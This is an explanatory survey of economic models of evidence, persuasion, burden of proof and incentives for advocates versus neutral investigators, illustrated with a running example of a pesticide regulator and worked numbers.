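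Some lies are impossible to refute. In Ben-Porath and Lipman's example, a pianist can prove the ability to play by playing, but nobody can prove that someone lacks it, because a pianist could play badly on purpose. Similarly, a pesticide maker could claim to have a ten-year study that found no harm, and the residents could not prove that the study doesn't exist.

*Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) shows how to deal with lies that nobody can refute. If such a claim had been true, someone would have had an extra piece of evidence. The decision-maker can ask for that evidence and conclude that the claim is false if nobody produces it. The regulator should therefore ask the maker for the study before asking the residents to disprove the claim.

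Ben-Porath and Lipman also show that no procedure can distinguish two states in which each party wants the same things and can prove the same things, because the parties will behave the same way in both. So if the right decision differs between two states but the parties' preferences do not, some party's evidence must differ for the decision-maker to choose correctly in both. Ben-Porath and Lipman prove that this condition is also sufficient, for two or more parties, if the decision-maker can impose large enough payments on them and certain quantities in the model are bounded. Every equilibrium then leads to the right decision, and nobody makes the extra payments. The result holds even if the parties can forge evidence, as long as forgery costs them something.

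This result is broader in some ways than Lipman and Seppi's, which assumes that all the parties can prove the same things and have conflicting preferences. But Ben-Porath and Lipman still assume that every party knows the true state, which is a strong assumption when the parties are people living beside a sprayed field.

### Parties who choose which tests to run

Advocates often don't know the truth and have to decide what to investigate. In models of Bayesian persuasion, a party chooses a test before anyone knows the truth, and everyone sees the test's design and its result. The party cannot hide a bad result, but it can choose a test whose errors favour its side.

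Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced the standard example in 2011. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 30 percent and convicts if it reaches 50 percent. The judge would acquit everyone without a test and convict 30 out of 100 defendants with a perfect one.

The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 flagged defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. No other test could produce more convictions, because at least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty and only 30 defendants are. The judge understands the test perfectly but gains nothing from it, because it replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions.

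Suppose there is also a defence lawyer who wants an acquittal regardless of guilt. Tests are free, and either side can order further tests of any group of defendants whose guilt remains uncertain. The defence will order a perfect test of the 60 flagged defendants, which clears the 30 innocent ones and halves the number of convictions.

The same argument rules out every other equilibrium in which doubt remains. If the judge would convict a group whose guilt is uncertain, the defence gains from testing it because some members are innocent, and if the judge would acquit, the prosecutor gains because some are guilty. That leaves only full revelation, which is an equilibrium because once one side has revealed everything, the other cannot undo it.

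### When competition can reduce information

Gentzkow and Kamenica ask when competition is sure not to reduce information, whatever the parties want. They compare the equilibrium with the tests the parties would choose together to maximise their combined payoff. Their condition is that, whatever tests the others run, each party can bring about on its own any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. They call such a setting "Blackwell-connected", after the measure of informativeness described earlier.

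When the condition holds, collusion never yields more information than competition. Suppose the collusive outcome were more informative than some equilibrium. The parties' combined payoff would be higher under collusion, so at least one of them would prefer the collusive outcome. That party could bring it about alone by running more tests, so the less informative outcome could not be an equilibrium. When the condition fails, competition reduces information for some preferences the parties could have.

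Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies. Each drug has a 20 percent chance of working well for a given consumer, independently of the other drug. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy the better-looking drug only if it has more than a 50 percent chance of working well for them. Each company can either reveal whether its own drug works well for each consumer or reveal nothing. The table shows the percentage of all consumers who buy from each company.

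| | Company B reveals nothing | Company B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company A reveals nothing | A 25, B 25 | A 40, B 20 |
| Company A reveals | A 20, B 40 | A 34, B 34 |

If company A reveals its results while B stays silent, A wins over the cautious consumers for whom its drug works. But it loses the less cautious ones for whom it doesn't, since they now prefer B's untested drug. Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does. Both therefore stay silent and sell to 25 percent of consumers each, although they would sell to 34 percent each if both revealed their results.

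The result changes if each company can also test the other's drug. A company then gains by exposing its rival's failures, and full revelation becomes an equilibrium. The regulator's problem in the original example is that each company alone controls some of the evidence.

The condition can also fail when each party could reveal the whole truth, because each must be able to match every intermediate level of informativeness too. Suppose each party can run any number of identical trials except exactly one. If one party runs two, the other cannot bring the total to three, so the condition fails. A limit on the number of trials can also make the condition fail, since two parties together can then run more than either could alone.

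Even when the condition holds, competition doesn't always produce the information the decision-maker needs most. The competitive and collusive outcomes may reveal different facts, with neither more informative in Blackwell's sense, and a particular regulator may prefer the collusive one. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that the parties choose their tests at the same time. When parties move in turn, one may withhold a result it would otherwise reveal because it expects an opponent to respond with damaging results.

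### Persuaders who test independently

In the prosecutor example, the defence's best reply was to test only the defendants whom the prosecutor's test had flagged. In practice, opposed parties often commission separate studies, and neither can fit its study to the other's results. The setting is then not Blackwell-connected. Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, show that competition still usually leads to full revelation if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

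The prosecutor's test flags 60 defendants, half of them guilty. Suppose the defence commissions an independent test that conclusively identifies one guilty person in ten and gives no result for anyone else. It identifies three of the 30 guilty defendants. The remaining group has 27 guilty and 30 innocent people, so their probability of guilt falls to 47 percent, and the judge acquits them all. The defence has reduced convictions from 60 to three by proving some of its own clients guilty.

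The prosecutor can answer with a different test, which flags all the guilty defendants and 27 of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 57 people: the three whom the defence's test identifies, 27 other guilty people and 27 innocent ones. The defence would want to change its test again, and so on.

This back-and-forth stops only when both tests are perfect. Either side can guarantee 30 convictions by ordering a perfect test, so every equilibrium must have exactly 30. If the defence's test is imperfect and leaves some innocent people under suspicion, the prosecutor can order a test that flags every guilty person and a very small share of the innocent. A flag from this test is strong enough evidence to outweigh anything short of proof of innocence. The judge will then convict all 30 guilty people and sometimes an innocent one, so the average number of convictions will exceed 30. The defence's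 test must therefore be perfect in equilibrium, and the same argument with the roles reversed shows that the prosecutor's must be too.

Ravindran and Cui prove that with two possible states, every equilibrium is fully revealing unless the parties are indifferent to all the possible tests. With more states, every equilibrium is fully revealing if and only if, for each pair of states, some party cares how uncertain the decision-maker remains between them, meaning that its payoff is not a linear function of the decision-maker's belief. When the decision-maker has a limited number of options, the competing parties almost always reveal enough for it to make the best choice. They may not reveal differences between states that call for the same decision, since neither has reason to care about them.

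These results depend on what the parties can test. Ravindran and Cui find that if each party has only a very limited set of independent tests, competition can lead to less information, even when the parties' interests are completely opposed. A version of their result still holds if each party has just one type of imperfect test and can repeat it as often as it likes. A residents' group that can afford only one small study cannot do this.

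### Agreements between the parties

Opposed parties may also agree to withhold evidence. Suppose approval would earn the pesticide maker €10 million, cost the residents €4 million, and cause €20 million of damage to people downstream. If the residents have proof of the harm, they will present it unless the maker pays them not to. A payment of €6 million would leave the maker €4 million better off than under a ban and the residents €2 million better off. The regulator would then in effect face a single party and have to rely on skepticism again.

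Parties that can pay each other reveal the truth only when doing so raises their combined payoff. This is a serious problem for a regulator who has to protect people outside the hearing, but not for a decision-maker who cares only about the parties' total welfare, because the right decision is then also the best one for the parties jointly.

Collusion can also increase information when each party controls different evidence. The drug companies would reveal everything if they formed a joint venture, because doing so would raise their combined sales from 50 to 68 percent of consumers. But if each company could run any number of trials covering both drugs, Gentzkow and Kamenica's theorem implies that a joint venture could never leave consumers better informed, whatever the pattern of demand. A competition authority that wants informed consumers would therefore need to know which trials each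 company can run.

Some agreements let each party veto disclosure. Lipman discusses a model by Onuchic and Ramos in which two team members have separate qualities and each wants to be rated highly. Suppose two pesticide makers run a joint study that gives each of their products an independent safety score, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. If either maker can publish the study alone, unraveling leads to full disclosure. If both must agree, each vetoes publication whenever its own score is below *t*, the regulator's estimate of that score when the study isn't published.

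The regulator cannot see who used the veto, so *t* must equal the average score of a maker in all the cases where at least one of the two scores is below *t*. Working this out gives

*t*² − 3*t* + 1 = 0,

so *t* is about 0.38. The makers publish only if both scores exceed that figure, and the study stays secret 62 percent of the time. Skepticism has less force here because a silent maker may have an excellent score and a partner with a bad one.

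A mutual veto between opposed parties is even worse. Suppose the maker and the residents settle a lawsuit and agree that neither will release the product's grade without the other's consent. The maker would consent only if the grade were above the regulator's estimate, and the residents only if it were below. They never both consent, whatever the grade, so even a fully skeptical regulator learns nothing from their silence and must keep its estimate at 2.5. A law that let either side give evidence to the regulator despite the agreement would restore full disclosure.

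## Burden of proof: two advocates against an equally informed arbitrator

Sometimes neither side has evidence to show, and a regulator that hears both must still decide who loses. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, describe a burden of proof as a court telling one party to produce evidence for its position or lose on that issue. In Shin (1998), *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, this rule is why competing advocates do better than a neutral investigator.

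Shin compares an adversarial procedure, in which an arbitrator hears two opposed parties, with one in which the arbitrator investigates alone. To avoid favoring the adversarial procedure just because the parties know more, Shin assumes that the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as they are. He proves that the adversarial procedure is still strictly better.

The parties in his model can hide evidence but not forge it, and they may have none. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, had already pointed out that unraveling fails when nobody can verify how much the parties know. Dye studied this problem with a single party, as did Jung and Kwon. With two parties, the arbitrator has to interpret the silence of both.

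### The mechanism in a simplified version

The following example is much simpler than Shin's model. Out of 100 pesticides, 50 are safe and 50 are harmful. Whether a pesticide is safe or harmful, its maker has an 80 percent chance of holding conclusive proof of which it is. The residents have a 40 percent chance, and a neutral investigator has a 60 percent chance, the average of the two.

The investigator finds proof for 60 products and has to guess about the other 40. Half of those guesses are wrong, so the regulator makes 20 errors and is right 80 percent of the time.

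At a hearing, the maker shows proof of safety and hides proof of harm, while the residents do the opposite. The maker proves that 40 of the 50 safe products are safe, and the residents prove that 20 of the 50 harmful products are harmful. The regulator therefore sees no proof for 40 products, of which 10 are safe and 30 are harmful. The investigator also leaves 40 products without proof, but half of those are safe and half are harmful.

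Silence is three times as likely for a harmful product (0.6) as for a safe one (0.2), so it raises the probability of harm from 50 to 75 percent, and the regulator should reject the product. It then errs on only 10 products, all of them safe ones that the maker could not prove safe, and is right 90 percent of the time. Shin means this sort of gain when he writes of extracting information from "apparently inconclusive contests".

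More generally, suppose that safe and harmful products are equally likely, and that the maker has proof with probability *a* and the residents with probability *b*. If silence counts against the maker, the regulator is right about every harmful product and a share *a* of the safe ones, so its accuracy is (1 + *a*)/2. If silence counts against the residents, its accuracy is (1 + *b*)/2. The burden should therefore fall on whichever side is more likely to have proof. An investigator who has proof with the average probability has an accuracy of (1 + (*a* + *b*)/2)/2. If the maker is more likely to have proof than the residents, the hearing is more accurate than the investigator by (*a* − *b*)/4, or 10 percentage points in the example.

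The advantage disappears when the parties are equally well informed. If both have a 60 percent chance of holding proof, neither presents any for 20 safe products and 20 harmful ones, so the regulator learns nothing from their silence. Whichever way it rules on these 40 products, it makes 20 errors, the same number as with the investigator.

In Shin's own, richer model, as Vaccari (2021) restates it in *Competition in Signaling*, the parties may be uninformed or see only a noisy signal of the truth, and an arbitrator who investigates alone gets a possibly noisy signal with some probability. Shin also requires the arbitrator to be as well informed as the parties only on average, so one party may know much more than the other in a particular case.

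### Increasing returns to a party's information

Shin's 1996 draft explained the superiority of the adversarial procedure differently, by "increasing marginal returns" to a party's information, meaning that further improvements are worth more than earlier ones. The arbitrator's own information does not have increasing returns. The simplified version shows the same contrast when the residents' chance of having proof stays at 40 percent.

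| Chance of having proof | Accuracy if this is the investigator's chance | Accuracy if this is the maker's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 70% |
| 20% | 60% | 70% |
| 40% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each equal increase in the investigator's chance of finding evidence reduces errors by the same amount, but improving the maker's chance of having proof reduces errors only once that chance exceeds the residents' 40 percent. Below 40 percent, the regulator approves the product when neither side offers proof, so a safe product is approved whether or not the maker can prove its safety. Above 40 percent, the regulator rejects the product unless the maker proves it safe, so each additional safe product the maker can prove safe means one fewer error.

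This makes it better for one side to know a lot than for both to know a moderate amount. If each side has a 60 percent chance of having proof, the hearing is right 80 percent of the time. If the chances are 80 and 40 percent, it is right 90 percent of the time. If they are 100 and 20 percent, it is always right, because a maker that certainly has proof stays silent only when its product is harmful. An investigator with the average of the two chances is right 80 percent of the time in all three cases.

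It also shows how parties that are equally informed on average can still beat an equally informed investigator. Suppose half of all disputes concern new pesticides, which the maker knows best, and half concern old ones, which nearby residents know best after years of living beside them. The better-informed side has proof 80 percent of the time and the other side 40 percent, so each party has proof in 60 percent of all disputes. A regulator that puts the burden of proof on the better-informed side in each dispute is still right 90 percent of the time.

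Hearing from the residents, the less-informed party, does not change that figure. A skeptical regulator that heard only from the maker of a new pesticide would reject every product without proof of safety, and it would still make 10 errors. The residents do help a naive regulator, which approves every product it hears nothing about. It would make 50 errors if it heard only from the maker, but 30 if it also heard from the residents.

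### Putting the burden on the right party

That naive regulator has put the burden of proof on the wrong party. It approves all 40 products that nobody proves safe or harmful, and 30 of them are harmful, so its accuracy falls to 70 percent, below the neutral investigator's 80 percent. A regulator that doesn't know which side is better informed and assigns the burden at random averages 80 percent, the same as the investigator. In this example, the hearing is more accurate than the investigator only if the regulator identifies the better-informed side more than half the time.

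The result also depends on the prior. Suppose 90 of the 100 pesticides are safe. At the hearing, neither side now has proof for 18 safe products and 6 harmful ones, so the regulator should approve them all, making 6 errors. The investigator finds no proof for 36 safe products and 4 harmful ones, and approving those leads to only 4 errors. Because the prior strongly favours safety, the burden of proof falls on the residents, who are less likely to have proof, and the hearing loses its advantage. With these chances of having proof, the hearing beats the investigator only if fewer than two thirds of the products are safe. If most products are harmful, the burden stays on the maker and the hearing keeps its advantage. The simplified version therefore departs from Shin's ranking when the prior strongly favours the better-informed side.

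Real evidence often comes in pieces, and the right burden of proof can then depend on what the regulator has already seen. Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, consider lawsuits such as a patient's claim that a physician was careless. Both sides have the basic evidence, and each may also have a further piece. Demougin and Fluet look for the rule that gives physicians the strongest incentive to take care, rather than the one that produces the fewest errors, but they reach a similar inference from silence.

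In one of their numerical examples, the basic evidence is 1.7 times as likely after careless treatment as after careful treatment, and a missing piece of evidence would point strongly towards one side. If both sides are equally likely to have the missing piece, their incentives to hide it cancel out, so the court can take the basic evidence at face value. The physician then loses unless the missing piece turns up and is favourable. But if the patient has an 80 percent chance of having the piece and the physician only 60 percent, the patient's silence is more suspicious. The ratio of 1.7 falls to about 0.95, and the patient loses. With the chances reversed, the ratio rises to about 3, and the same basic evidence leads to the opposite verdict.

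Even a court that reasons perfectly may put the burden on the wrong party if showing evidence costs something. In the earlier example of 50 safe and 50 harmful pesticides, if everyone expects the regulator to approve when it hears nothing, the maker has no reason to pay to prove safety. The regulator then hears nothing about all 50 safe products and the 30 harmful ones that the residents cannot prove harmful. A product in this group is 62.5 percent likely to be safe, so approving is the regulator's best response, and it remains stuck at 70 percent accuracy although its beliefs fit everyone's behaviour. In another equilibrium, everyone expects rejection, the residents save their money, and the regulator is right 90 percent of the time.

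Demougin and Fluet find the same problem in their courts and suggest two remedies. A legislature or higher court can tell judges which party bears the burden of proof in a class of cases. Alternatively, a judge can announce during the proceedings how the case will end if nobody produces more evidence. This gives the judge a more inquisitorial role, but the parties still supply the evidence.

A court can also choose where to put the burden of proof by comparing costs. In Hay and Spier's model, both parties have the evidence and know what it shows, so the court reaches the right decision wherever it puts the burden, and its choice affects only the cost of proof. Suppose proof costs the maker €100,000 and the residents €300,000, and 90 percent of products are safe. If the maker has the burden, it pays for proof in the 90 percent of cases where the product is safe, which averages €90,000 across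 all cases. If the residents have the burden, they pay for proof only in the other 10 percent, which averages €30,000. Putting the burden on the residents is therefore cheaper, even though proof costs them three times as much.

Hay and Spier also separate the burden of proof from the standard of proof, which is how sure a court must be before it finds against the defendant. Suppose the court knows that the defendant has a reliable videotape of the event and would show it if it were favourable. If the defendant doesn't show the tape, the court can infer that it is unfavourable, whether the standard is 1 percent or 99 percent.

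When the decision is a number rather than a choice between two sides, reporting costs can make it worthwhile to refuse to hear one party. Emons and Fluet (2016), in *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, note that a decision-maker in Shin's setting would gain nothing by doing so. But if the most likely amounts of damages lie in the middle of the range and both parties face the same reporting cost, neither reports those amounts, because the decision would improve too little for them to justify the cost. Barring one party can mean that rarer amounts go unreported instead, which does less harm. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* also qualifies Shin's case for advocacy, because a party that must pay to disclose may reveal less when another source is present.

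All these calculations assume that nobody can forge evidence. Shin expected violations of this assumption to limit his result, and Vaccari has since shown that the ranking can reverse when parties can distort their reports at a cost.

### Two sources against one

Vaccari describes Shin's model as a choice between two pieces of biased information and one piece of unbiased information. It is therefore unclear whether the hearing does better because its sources are advocates or because it has two of them.

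Now suppose the neutral investigator has both sources, and the maker's chance of having proof is independent of the residents'. Both lack proof for 12 percent of products (0.2 times 0.6), so out of every 100 products the investigator has to guess on 12 and gets 6 wrong. Its accuracy is 94 percent, against 90 percent for the hearing. The hearing gets four more wrong because the residents hide proof that a product is safe when the maker has none. If each party has a 60 percent chance of having proof, the gap is wider, at 92 percent against 80.

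The gap depends on how much the two sources overlap. If the residents have proof only when the maker does too, their source adds nothing, and the investigator and the hearing are both right in 90 percent of cases. If the residents have proof whenever the maker does not, the investigator always finds the truth, but the hearing still gets 10 percent of cases wrong.

An investigator with both sources can never do worse than the hearing, because it could ignore the evidence the parties would have hidden and apply the same burden of proof. Shin's theorem therefore does not show that advocates make better use of a given body of evidence than a neutral investigator would. Iossa and Palumbo let the investigator search as many times as both parties combined and found that the investigator misses less evidence.

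Shin's comparison still applies when a neutral investigator cannot get what the parties know. A maker remembers which trials went badly, and residents know when they fell ill, but an outsider may not know whom to ask. In the example, an outside investigator would need an 80 percent chance of finding proof to match the hearing. But if a regulator can compel both sides to hand over everything they have, comparing the hearing with an investigator with only average knowledge makes advocacy look better than it is.

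The two sources need not belong to opposing parties, either. Suppose the residents' source belonged to a second party that also wanted approval. Both parties would then stay silent about every harmful product, but about only the 6 safe ones for which neither had proof. A regulator that rejected a product when both stayed silent would be right 94 percent of the time, as often as the investigator with both sources.

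Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee (2018), in *On the optimality of diverse expert panels in persuasion games*, found that for a decision-maker choosing among biased experts, a panel with opposed aims is best only if the experts tend to be informed or uninformed together. The pesticide example can show why if the regulator has to state a probability of harm instead of approving or rejecting. The table gives the average squared error of the regulator's estimate when each of two advisers has a 60 percent chance of holding proof.

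| Panel | Advisers informed independently | Advisers always informed together |
|---|---|---|
| One for the maker, one for the residents | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both for the maker | 0.07 | 0.14 |

When two advisers for the maker are informed independently, both lack proof for only 16 percent of safe products, so their joint silence is strong evidence of harm. When they always have proof together, the second adviser adds nothing, and both hide proof of harm that an adviser for the residents would have shown. In this example, the opposed panel gives the smaller error when both advisers lack proof in more than 25 percent of cases.

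## Paid search: why one investigator may not look for both sides

In the examples so far, each party or investigator had a fixed chance of holding proof. In practice, somebody has to look for evidence, and the decision-maker often can't tell how hard that person looked. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked how to pay for this effort. They found that two people, each rewarded for one side, can cost less than one person who has to look for evidence on both. Neither of the two has a stake in the decision at the start, and they become advocates only because of how they are paid.

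### Two causes and three decisions

Suppose a regulator lets farmers spray a pesticide twice a season. It can cut this to one spraying, raise it to three, or leave the rule alone. Spraying may harm neighbours more than the regulator has assumed, which would favour a cut. Pests may also destroy more of the crop than it has assumed, which would favour a third spraying. Dewatripont and Tirole call such reasons for change "causes" and assume that they are independent, so evidence about one is not evidence about the other. The status quo is right if neither cause is real, and also if both are, because they then balance.

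Searching for evidence of one cause takes an amount *K* of effort, which the regulator cannot observe. In *Sequential Advocacy*, Beniers, Dur and Swank's (2003) restatement of the model, a search can find hard evidence only if the cause is real. Suppose each cause is real 60 percent of the time, and a search for a real cause succeeds half the time. A search then finds evidence with probability *x* = 0.3. Everyone sees the evidence, and nobody can forge or hide it. The regulator changes the rule if it has evidence for only one cause, and keeps the rule if it has evidence for both or for neither.

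The searcher's pay can depend only on the decision. Anyone can check which rule the regulator adopted, but a bonus for good evidence would be hard to enforce, because the parties could disagree about what counts as good and a court could not settle the dispute. Pay also cannot be negative. A fixed wage would not work, because the searcher would collect it without searching.

### One investigator or two advocates

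Suppose the regulator hires one investigator and pays *w* for any change to the rule and nothing for the status quo. If the investigator searches for both causes in 100 such cases, it finds evidence of harm alone in 21, evidence of crop losses alone in 21, both in 9 and neither in 49. The rule changes in the 42 cases with evidence on only one side. If it searches only for harm, it finds evidence in 30 cases, and the rule changes in all of them.

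The second search therefore adds only 12 paid cases, because it produces 21 new changes but cancels 9 that the first search would have produced. Finding evidence for both causes is as bad for the investigator as finding none, because the regulator keeps the rule either way.

In general, searching for both causes earns the investigator 2*x*(1 − *x*)*w* − 2*K* on average, and searching for one earns *xw* − *K*. The investigator does both searches only if

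*x*(1 − 2*x*)*w* ≥ *K*.

At *x* = 0.3, *w* must be at least 8.3*K*. The regulator pays *w* in 42 percent of cases, so the expected pay is 3.5*K* for searches that cost 2*K*. Economists call the extra 1.5*K* a rent, meaning pay beyond the cost of doing the work.

Now suppose the regulator hires two advocates. One earns *w* only if the regulator cuts the number of sprayings, and the other only if it allows a third. An advocate that searches wins if it finds evidence and its opponent doesn't, which has probability *x*(1 − *x*). An advocate that doesn't search earns nothing. Each therefore searches if

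*x*(1 − *x*)*w* ≥ *K*.

At *x* = 0.3, the reward only needs to be about 4.8*K*. Each advocate wins it 21 percent of the time, so it expects to earn *K*, the cost of its search. The regulator gets the same evidence as before for 2*K* in total.

| Chance that a search finds evidence | Investigator's reward for a change | Investigator's expected pay | Each advocate's reward for winning | Both advocates' expected pay |
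|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5*K* | 2.25*K* | 11.1*K* | 2*K* |
| 0.3 | 8.3*K* | 3.5*K* | 4.8*K* | 2*K* |
| 0.4 | 12.5*K* | 6*K* | 4.2*K* | 2*K* |
| 0.45 | 22.2*K* | 11*K* | 4.0*K* | 2*K* |
| 0.5 | Impossible | – | 4.0*K* | 2*K* |

A single investigator becomes more expensive as searching becomes more effective, because it more often finds evidence for both sides, which cancels out. At *x* = 0.5, the second search prevents as many changes as it produces, so no reward for change makes it worthwhile. Rewarding the investigator when the status quo is kept doesn't help either, since it could collect that reward without searching.

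The saving comes from rewarding each person for one side only, not just from hiring a second person. Suppose two neutral colleagues divide the causes between them and each earns *w* for any change. Their evidence would still cancel out 9 times in 100, so each would need 8.3*K*, and their expected pay would total 7*K*.

When *x* is below one half, the result also depends on the rule that pay cannot be negative. If the regulator could charge the investigator a fee of 1.5*K* for taking the job, it would get the rent back. When *x* is one half or more, a fee wouldn't help, because the investigator still wouldn't do both searches.

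These calculations assume that the investigator commits to both searches in advance. An investigator that sees the first result before starting the second search is even harder to motivate. Once it has found evidence of harm, it expects a reward that a search for crop losses could only take away. To keep it searching, the regulator would have to pay more for the status quo than for a cut. The regulator would also have to pay more for a third spraying than for the status quo, or the investigator would stop whenever the first search found nothing. But then evidence of harm would always lower the investigator's pay, so it would skip the search for harm. No pay based on the decision alone can therefore get both searches done, however small *x* is.

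### When one side finds evidence early

Advocates can also become discouraged if they hear about each other's results. Beniers and colleagues add a second round of searching to the model, so an advocate that finds nothing can try again. The second attempt is less likely to succeed, because the first failure makes it less likely that the cause is real. In the spraying example, that probability falls from 60 to 43 percent, and the chance of finding evidence falls from 30 to about 21 percent.

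Suppose the advocate for a cut finds evidence of harm in the first round, and the advocate for a third spraying finds nothing. The second advocate can no longer win a third spraying, but it can still preserve the status quo by finding evidence of crop losses. If it earns nothing for the status quo, it will stop searching, and the regulator may cut the number of sprayings when it should have left the rule alone.

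The regulator must therefore pay for the status quo as well. A search has a 0.21 chance of success, so that reward has to be 4.7*K* to cover the cost of searching. But an advocate can now earn 4.7*K* by doing nothing when neither side has evidence. To make it search in that case, the regulator must pay another 4.7*K* for a win, or 9.3*K* altogether. Each piece of evidence moves the decision one step, and the advocate that finds the evidence must gain 4.7*K* from that step.

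The two advocates' pay then adds up to 9.3*K* whatever the regulator decides, although their searches cost only 3.4*K* on average. If the advocates could present evidence only at the end of the second round, neither would know that it had fallen behind. The regulator could then go back to paying only for wins, and the advocates' expected total pay would fall to 4.2*K*. A small rent would remain because the reward has to be large enough to justify the less promising second search, which makes it generous for an advocate who succeeds in the first.

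Beniers and colleagues show that offering the discouraged advocate a new contract after its opponent's find would lead both advocates to put off searching until the second round, in the hope of better terms. A third person hired at that point could do the remaining search without creating this incentive.

In their own solution, the advocates take turns. The advocate for a cut searches first. If it finds evidence, the regulator offers the other advocate a reward for restoring the status quo. If it finds nothing, the reward is for a third spraying. Either way, the second advocate can gain only by searching, so it needs no rent.

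| Arrangement | Rounds | Chance of finding evidence for a cause | Total expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both search twice, and finds become known at once | 2 | 45% | 9.3*K* |
| Both search twice, and finds stay secret until the end | 2 | 45% | 4.2*K* |
| One search each, in turn | 2 | 30% | 2*K* |
| Two searches each, in turn | 4 | 45% | 4.2*K* |

Taking turns saves money but either takes longer or produces less evidence. Beniers and colleagues use this trade-off to explain why many European governments prepare budgets in stages. Spending ministries first argue for more money, and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut their proposals.

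When there are only two possible decisions, going in turn has a simpler advantage, because the regulator may not need the second search. Suppose it can only cut the number of sprayings or keep the rule, and will keep the rule unless someone shows evidence of harm. It then needs to ask about crop losses only if such evidence appears, which lowers the average cost of searching from 2*K* to 1.3*K*.

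### Paying for evidence or for results

The case for two advocates depends heavily on the assumption that pay can be based only on the decision. If the regulator can pay for each piece of evidence, one investigator is enough. A reward of *K*/*x* for each piece, or 3.3*K* at *x* = 0.3, makes each search worthwhile whatever the other search finds. Expected pay is then 2*K*, the same as for two advocates.

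Allowing more possible decisions can have the same effect. Suppose the regulator responds to evidence for both causes by allowing a third spraying but banning all spraying near houses. That decision shows that the investigator found both pieces of evidence, so the regulator can in effect pay for evidence by paying 3.3*K* for a simple cut or increase and 6.7*K* for the compromise. One investigator is therefore a problem only when finding both pieces of evidence leads to the same decision as finding neither.

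Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, writes that paying separately for the quantity or quality of evidence would probably motivate research better than distorting the rules of decision, but that such payments are sometimes not feasible. If a regulator can count studies but not judge their quality, paying for quantity might produce many bad ones.

Kim (2014), in *Partisan Advocates*, extends Dewatripont and Tirole's model to contracts that reward agents for the information they provide. Advocacy keeps an advantage under these contracts, but for a different reason. Kim finds that partisans, who care about the decision for its own sake, cost less to hire than impartial agents, especially under advocacy.

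In the spraying example, suppose the regulator pays for evidence and each advocate also gains 2*K* personally if its side wins. A search gives an advocate a 21 percent chance of that gain, which is worth 0.42*K*, so the regulator has to cover the other 0.58*K*, or 1.16*K* for both advocates. A single investigator who privately wanted a cut would also look for harm for 0.58*K*. But it would need 1.18*K* to look for crop losses, because finding them might prevent the cut, for a total of 1.76*K*. An impartial investigator would cost 2*K*. A party with a large enough personal stake would search without pay.

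The regulator could also base the investigator's pay on how the decision turns out. In *Producing and Manipulating Information*, Dur and Swank (2001) study a policy maker who hires one consultant to investigate a project with uncertain consequences before approving or rejecting it. The consultant gets a fixed fee for advising against the project. If it advises in favour, its fee depends on whether the project turns out well or badly, so recommending the project without investigating risks the lower fee. Dur and Swank show that the right fees make a consultant who doesn't mind risk work exactly as hard as the policy maker would want and give an honest recommendation.

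Here one neutral investigator is enough, even though nobody else can verify what it learned. But the method works only if results arrive soon enough to base pay on them, and the harm from a pesticide might take decades to appear. The policy maker also sees no results from a project it rejects. A consultant who dislikes risk will want compensation for the chance that good advice turns out badly. Zermeño Valles (2012), in *Essays on the Principal-Expert Problem*, found that a single pay scheme is never the best way to motivate an expert whose findings nobody can verify, and that it is better to offer several schemes and let the expert choose.

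### Investigators who care about the answer

Many investigators take pride in their work and would search for both causes without a bonus. If pride makes each search worth half its cost to the person who does it, all the rewards in the first table fall by half. The single investigator still costs more than two advocates and still won't do both searches when *x* is one half or more. If pride makes each search worth its full cost, one investigator on a fixed wage will do everything the regulator wants.

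An investigator can care about the right decision without taking pride in each search. In one of Stephenson's examples, an agency has the same goals as the legislature it serves but still does too little research because it bears the cost. The agency must decide whether to adopt a pollution rule. The rule's benefits are 50 with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/4 and 100 with probability 1/4. Its economic costs are equally likely to be 40 or 60. The agency can learn the benefits for 12 and the economic costs for 4.

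| What the agency learns | Improvement in the decision | Cost of research | Net gain to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Economic costs only | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Benefits only | 12.5 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Both | 15 | 16 | −1 |

The legislature would like the agency to learn both the economic costs and the benefits, but the agency studies only the costs, which are easier to research. Stephenson points out that the legislature can gain by forbidding the agency to consider costs. The agency then studies the benefits, and the decision improves by 12.5 instead of 5, even though the agency has to ignore relevant facts.

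Dividing the work between two officials can also help when both want the right answer. Stephenson describes a planning board that doesn't know whether a land-use rule would raise or lower housing density, or whether higher density would be good for the town. Knowing both facts is worth 10 to everyone involved, knowing only one is worth 3, and learning each costs 6. A single official would pay 12 to gain 10, or 6 to gain 3, and so does nothing. If two officials each take one question and expect the other to answer theirs, each can pay 6 to raise the value of the decision from 3 to 10.

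In another equilibrium, neither official works because each expects the other to be idle. Taking turns removes this equilibrium, since the second official will work if the first has. This argument for dividing the work applies even without advocates, but only if the facts are worth more together than apart. Stephenson thinks people's information more often overlaps, so adding people gives each one less reason to search.

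Disagreement can give people a reason to search even if they all want the right answer. Stephenson imagines a panel of three appeal judges who each value a correct ruling at 100. Any of them can find the correct answer for certain, but doing the work reduces that value by 40 for the judge who does it. After a quick look at the case, judges from one party see a 75 percent chance that the lower court was right, while judges from the other party see a 25 percent chance. If all three come from the first party, each expects 75 from upholding the decision straight away and only 60 after doing the work, so nobody does it. A lone judge from the other party expects only 25 if the majority upholds the decision, and so does the work to get 60 instead. What that judge finds can then change the majority's minds.

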